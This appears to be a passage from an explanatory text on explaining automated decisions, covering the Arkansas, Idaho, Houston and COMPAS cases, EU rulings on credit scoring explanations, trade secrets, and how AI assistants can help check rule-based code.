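
Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, sued the state on behalf of several people whose hours had fallen. Officials struggled to explain the reductions in court too. The lawsuits revealed that the company that wrote the software had used a version of the rules that ignored problems related to diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

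Someone could have found the first error by working through the written rules by hand for one person with diabetes and comparing the result with the software's. The check required a person who understood the rules and had the time, not a new method or a view inside a neural network, and apparently nobody at the state agency had done it.

Other mistakes came from the answers nurses entered. In one assessment, a nurse recorded that a person had no foot problems because the foot had been amputated. A programmer would not have found this mistake by checking the code, but a nurse who knew how the software used the answer might have recorded it differently.

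In 2018 a state judge struck down the rule because Arkansas hadn't given the public proper notice of it. The lawsuits exposed the errors, but the officials' inability to explain the system wasn't the legal reason the state lost.

### AI assistants as readers of code

In 2026 a state agency could give an AI assistant its written rules and its supplier's program and ask where the two differ. Such assistants can read and rewrite programs of hundreds of thousands of lines, longer than the French tax program, which took outside researchers more than a year to interpret. A shortage of programmers is therefore becoming a poor excuse for not explaining rule-based systems, provided that the agency has the code and lets the assistant read it.

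An assistant can still be wrong, and its explanation may sound just as convincing when it is. The advantage of rule-based code is that anyone can check the explanation by running the program. If the assistant says that payments of 840 a month would have been low enough, the loan officer can enter 840 and then 841 and see whether the decision changes, without having to read the code or trust the assistant.

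The bank's three rules are short enough to check completely, but a few trial runs can't establish what a tax program does for everyone. If an assistant rewrites such a program, the agency should run both versions on many past and invented cases and examine every difference. It should pay special attention to rare cases, since a few trial runs could easily miss something like the French program's unusual rounding.

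Agreement between the two versions also doesn't show that either is right. A perfect rewrite of the Arkansas software would still have left out diabetes. An assistant that read only the code could have correctly explained everyone's hours without noticing the error, so it also needs the rules the code is meant to follow.

Reasons are the hardest to check. If a loan officer asks why R2 sets the limit at 0.35, an assistant can easily suggest that people with higher debts default more often. That may be true, but it may not be why somebody chose 0.35. Unless the assistant can point to a memo or a study, the officer should treat its answer as a guess.

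Assistants help less with neural networks. They can read the code that runs a network, but that code is usually short and explains little about any particular refusal, which depends on the weights. They can still do much of the work of investigating a network. AI agents already write descriptions of neurons and test those descriptions. An assistant could also run thousands of altered applications through the network for a loan officer who has never used an explanation tool, and warn him that an attribution depends on the chosen baseline.

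The officer can check a counterfactual from a network as easily as one from the rule list. But if the assistant says that some unit inside the network represents "unstable employment", somebody has to test that description as interpretability researchers do, and even if it passes, most of the network may remain unexplained. So the assistant can make up for a bank's lack of specialists, but it can't yet explain what specialists don't understand either.

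Assistants may help the recipients of explanations most by putting rules into ordinary language. In *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026), 25 practitioners, mostly software developers, read requirements that software had derived from regulations. With plain-language explanations, their average rating of their own understanding rose from 3.29 to 4.17, and the rate at which they identified possible problems rose from 40.0% to 59.2%. The second result is more convincing because people can overrate their own understanding.

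A Universal Credit claimant could similarly show an assistant her statement and ask what might be missing. A good assistant would ask whether anyone in her household is disabled or cares for a disabled person, and could then point her to the relevant regulation. Taking that regulation to the department would be safer than relying on the assistant's word. But if the department had overwritten her earlier statement and she hadn't saved a copy, the assistant couldn't tell her what was in it.

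## Trade secrets and the legal duty to explain

Good records and skilled staff don't help an applicant if the bank or its software vendor can legally refuse to show her how the system works. Companies that refuse usually say the system is a trade secret.

### What counts as a trade secret

A 2016 EU directive, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), sets three conditions for information to be a trade secret. It must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't readily get it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. American definitions are similar. One, quoted in a ruling by the Texas Attorney General, covers "all forms and types of information" if the owner has taken reasonable measures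 to protect it and it has economic value because others don't know it.

None of these conditions concerns complexity. A network's 60 million weights can qualify, and so can the 0.35 in R2, if it would be valuable to rival lenders and the bank has kept it secret. A short rule may need more protection, since an employee who has read it once can remember it and tell a competitor.

A short rule is also harder to keep secret while explaining decisions. Under the secret formula from earlier, the bank refuses anyone whose debt-to-income ratio, minus 0.02 for each year in the job, is above 0.30. Suppose the bank sends each refused applicant a letter stating the highest ratio it would have accepted from her. That limit is 0.36 for an applicant with 3 years in her job and 0.32 for one with 1 year. Anyone who sees both letters and guesses that the limit rises in a straight line can work out the whole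 formula. Two letters about a large network would reveal very little of it. The owner of a simple formula may therefore have more to lose by explaining it, even though it is easier to explain.

### Three secret scores in American courts

The US Constitution bars public bodies from depriving anyone of liberty or property without due process of law, which includes a fair chance to contest the decision. Courts in Idaho, Texas and Wisconsin have applied this requirement to secret scoring systems, none of which used a neural network.

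#### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho's Medicaid program sets a yearly budget for the care of adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community. The US District Court for the District of Idaho described the method in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016). An assessor visited each person and filled in a roughly six-page form on needs such as feeding and toileting. A spreadsheet then started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For a woman the court calls K.C., the fixed sum was $24,476.75. The spreadsheet subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

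Checking this would have required only addition. But according to the ACLU, the civil-liberties group whose lawyers sued, when people asked how Idaho had arrived at the dollar amounts, the state replied that this was a trade secret. The secret had no obvious commercial value, since no one competes with the state to run its Medicaid program. A judge ordered disclosure within weeks. The ACLU of Idaho's case summary, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adds that the injunction also stopped the cuts and that an appeals court upheld it in 2015.

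Once the plaintiffs could examine the spreadsheet, they could also ask where its amounts came from. The state had calculated them with statistical software from records of past participants, so the system was a readable formula fitted to data. The state started with 3,512 records, discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and ended up with 733 that the software could use. One discarded record listed a participant's budget as $24 million. A program manager estimated that about 15% of participants might need more than the formula gave them, but the state had never checked how many budgets were too low. K.C.'s trace would have shown that her age reduced her budget by $3,190.68, but not that this figure was based on such poor data.

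In March 2016 the court held that the state was arbitrarily depriving participants of their property and ordered substantial new safeguards, as the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* reports. The ACLU of Idaho later announced a further ruling against secrecy in the same case, concerning the Supports Intensity Scale, an assessment tool that 20 states were using.

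#### Houston's teachers

The Houston school district rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical model licensed from the software company SAS. Roughly, the model compares how much a teacher's students improved on standardized tests with the average improvement across the state. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas described the final steps, which were not secret, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). Dividing the teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, gives an index. An index of 2 or more earned the highest of five ratings, and anything below −2 the lowest. A teacher with a score of −3 would get the lowest rating if the standard error were 1.4 (an index of about −2.1), but the second lowest if it were 1.6 (about −1.9).

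SAS kept the software that produced the scores secret, even from the district. In 2012 the district made low scores a reason for not renewing a teacher's contract, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Yet it admitted that it never checked the scores and that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, although he had far more access to the code than any teacher did.

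Teachers facing dismissal have a right to reasons detailed enough to let them show any error. The court found that the evidence amply supported the teachers' claim that they hadn't received such reasons. In this pretrial ruling, it granted part of the district's request to dismiss the case but let this claim proceed. *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017) reproduces a passage in which the court says that when a public agency bases such decisions on secret algorithms incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy. Under this remedy, SAS wouldn't have to publish its algorithms, but the district couldn't use them to dismiss teachers while they stayed secret. France's Conseil constitutionnel took much the same approach to public decisions made by algorithm alone.

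#### A prison sentence in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS, the hand-designed score compared earlier with three rules, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. When he ruled out probation, the trial judge mentioned these ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

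Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, would not disclose how the tool weighs its factors, and Loomis argued that he therefore couldn't tell whether his sentence rested on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). His report listed 21 questions with their answers, such as 12 previous arrests, and the court reasoned that he could check these and argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. It also noted that the judge had seen only the same copy of the report that Loomis had.

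Correct answers don't guarantee a correct score, though. In Arkansas, the software would have ignored a person's diabetes even if a nurse had filled in the form perfectly. The judge knew as little as the defendant, which isn't reassuring either. An expert witness had testified that the court didn't even know which state's population COMPAS was comparing Loomis with.

The court did restrict the use of COMPAS. Judges must not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it must not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Reports that include a score must also warn the judge that the weighting is secret, that nobody has yet validated the score for Wisconsin, that some studies suggest it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk, and that such tools need constant updating. Even with these warnings, a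 judge who can't see the weighting has no way to know how far to discount the score. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that all seven justices agreed on the result, two of them with separate opinions.

The three outcomes are easier to reconcile given how much depended on the score in each case. The Wisconsin trial judge gave other reasons and said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. In Idaho, the spreadsheet set the budget, and some Houston teachers received letters that gave their scores as a reason for dismissal. The model's complexity seems to have made no difference. But this distinction relies on judges knowing how much a score influenced them, and people often misjudge that. The distinction also doesn't help the loan applicant, because these due process rights apply only against public bodies.

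### The principles actually applied

In the EU, data protection law gives people rights against companies as well. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that seriously affects her. Lawyers argued for years about what that phrase requires, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* settles much of the dispute.

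A mobile phone company had refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An expert whom a Viennese court appointed thought that CK needed at least four things:

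- the personal data that went into the score
- the formula
- the value the formula gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert would have added a list of scores from the same calculation for the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself, and the system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The court suggested that telling the person affected how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation, might be enough.

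If the loan applicant lived in the EU, the bank couldn't satisfy this duty by sending her the formulas for h1 and h2, but sending her R1 to R3 would probably be enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says without qualification that handing over an algorithm is not enough. But the judgment's reason is that people can't understand a complex formula, and that reason doesn't apply to three short rules. If the bank used the network, it could tell her that it would have accepted payments of 810 a month. So the duty may not require the bank to overcome the inherent barrier of interpreting a large network's steps.

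The words "actually applied" mean that a bank couldn't decide by one formula and then take its reasons from a simplified version that ranks people differently, or from a language model that makes up something plausible. But the court's own suggestion fits these words rather badly, because a counterfactual about payments can be true without stating any principle. National courts will have to decide when a counterfactual is enough.

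The court also ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the protected information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. It held that EU law doesn't allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A judge who sees the real calculation can also check whether the company's explanation is true, which CK couldn't do from a letter.

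This compromise is sensible but slow and expensive, and few people would spend years in court over a phone contract. An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what the company had to tell CK.

### SCHUFA's weights

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the same article to the credit bureau SCHUFA in four judgments of 21 October 2026. SCHUFA calculates its scores by matching a person's record with those of statistical groups. In 2023 it had sent each of the four claimants a letter listing the data it stored and the scores it had passed on to businesses, with a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history. The parties disputed how much each type counted.

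*SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes the full judgments. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases go back to a Dresden court that had ruled against it. That court must now examine whether each score determined if a business would deal with the claimant. This matters because the EU court's 2023 SCHUFA ruling treated a score as an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it. The claimants must also reword two requests that the judges found too vague.

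The court's reasoning favours SCHUFA much less than the result does. Where a score was decisive, SCHUFA has to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It can't refuse merely by calling its method a business secret. The judges also criticized six regional appeal courts for demanding too much proof from consumers. That matters because a bank knows how it used a refused customer's score, but she can rarely prove it. But the judges doubted that the right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

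A consumer who learned from the weights that her address counted as much as her past defaults could object to that, but she still wouldn't know what would have got her the loan. The counterfactual that the EU court suggested would give her that information.

### Which systems the duties cover

Article 15 of the GDPR applies equally to the bank's rule list and to its network, because the GDPR doesn't distinguish between rules that people wrote and functions fitted to data. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. That right doesn't cover the decisions of software that only executes rules people wrote, because such software isn't AI under the Act.

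The EU AI Act lists software that decides who is eligible for public benefits as high-risk, but only if it counts as AI. If an EU country ran a scheme like Robodebt, which applied fixed arithmetic to everyone, the people affected would have no right to an explanation under Article 86, although they would if a neural network did the same job. They could still rely on the GDPR if the decision was fully automated. Article 86 doesn't require full automation, so its absence would matter most where an official signs whatever the software produces.

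The rule is different for loans, as Górski (2026) explains in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and the new consumer credit directive provides it for loans. When a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision. This right covers both of the bank's systems, even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

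| Duty | Does it cover the bank's rule list? | Does it cover the bank's network? | What the bank must explain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes, if the decision is fully automated | Yes, if the decision is fully automated | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| EU consumer credit directive, Article 18 | Yes | Yes | The assessment, its logic and its effect on the decision |
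| EU AI Act, Article 86 | No | Not where the credit directive gives the same right | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Yes | Yes | The principal reasons for the refusal |

Member states have had to apply the credit directive since 20 November 2026. Germany was late in preparing, as the Bundestag's committee report on its bill, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), dates from April, five months after the deadline for passing the bill. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so lawyers could argue about whether it is postponed too.

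In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation require a lender to give specific reasons for a refusal. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. But under the official commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of employment" is acceptable. The bank could send the applicant the same two or three phrases whichever system it used, and she would not learn the 840 or the 810. The US consumer finance regulator withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty remains because it comes from the statute and the regulation, neither of which makes an exception for complex models.

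### When secrecy is worth protecting

Companies' two main arguments for secrecy are that a lender will spend less on developing a good model if competitors can copy it for free, and that people will game a system they understand. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that both can be true. Gaming wastes effort and makes decisions less accurate. Copying may discourage innovation, although disclosure can also help others build something better.

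Gaming here means only behaviour that gets people results they don't deserve, so paying off a debt doesn't count. An applicant who reads rule R1 and asks a penniless friend to sign as guarantor is gaming the rule, but the bank can prevent this by checking the friend's income. A defendant who learns how COMPAS weighs past arrests can't reduce the number he already has.

They object mainly that the organization asking for secrecy has its own interests. They treat those who design and use decision systems as the public's agents in the economist's sense, people who act on behalf of others but may put themselves first. Secrecy can then hide bias, wasted money or laziness. The article opens with an Amazon CV-screening program that systematically disadvantaged women. Idaho fits the argument better, because the state invoked secrecy and the formula turned out to rest on data the state had never properly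 checked.

Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with error rates, which an organization can publish without revealing how its system works. If the errors mostly go one way, or fall much more heavily on some groups than others, the law would presume that the organization must disclose more unless it can justify the pattern. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 90 good borrowers for each bad one it wrongly accepts. That could suit the bank, which loses much more on a default than by turning away a good borrower, but it harms the 90 people refused.

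Those errors are hard to measure. The bank knows which of its borrowers defaulted, but not which of the people it refused would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to some of them. Public agencies may have better evidence. Before Idaho abolished its human review of budgets, reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. People with generous budgets had no reason to ask for a review, so the figure exaggerates how often the formula was wrong. Still, it was high enough to justify a closer look, and the state could have published it without revealing any of the amounts in the spreadsheet.

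The article also argues for options between full secrecy and full disclosure. Applicants, the public and competitors want different information, so the law can require different disclosures for each audience or require disclosure in stages. The applicant could get her data and a counterfactual, and the public could get error rates and a description of the training data. Auditors working under confidentiality agreements could see the weights, which are worth most to a competitor.

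Explaining individual decisions while keeping the system secret works better for a large network than for a short rule, because anyone who collects a few applicants' letters can reconstruct the short rule. A court must then choose between protecting the secret and informing the applicant. It should usually favor the applicant, because learning the 0.35 cutoff saves a rival little more than a study of past defaults, while a refused applicant needs it to tell how close she came to approval.

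### Whether an explanation is enough

Górski doubts that technical explanations give consumers what the law entitles them to, even when companies provide them in full. A bank might tell someone that being 55 contributed 40% to his rejection, or that it would have accepted him at 50. Either statement might satisfy a disclosure duty, but he couldn't tell from either whether a lender may legally count his age against him. Górski calls the result a regulatory fiction, in which a company formally complies with a transparency rule but the consumer gains nothing of substance.

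Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. A scientist may get an idea from a dream, but she has to defend it with evidence. A judge's written reasons likewise have to show that the law supports the ruling, however the judge arrived at it. Górski wants the right to an explanation to include a legal justification as well as a technical account.

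Such a justification could use the credit directive's standard, which requires lenders to base their assessment on relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other economic circumstances. The information must also be necessary and proportionate. R2's debt ratio clearly meets this standard, and time in a job probably does. The rule that refuses people who fill in the form in capital letters relies on information that doesn't, however well it predicts default. A trace would show the applicant that the bank had used that rule, and she could cite the directive to argue that it shouldn't have.

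The same demand would have been useful against Robodebt, whose calculation was easy to explain but had no basis in law. But a justification is useful only if it concerns the rule the bank really applied, so courts would have to insist on both parts of Górski's broad reading. The EU court's phrase "actually applied" already gives them a basis for insisting on the technical part. It offers less support for the legal part, because *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires a company to state its principles but not to defend them.
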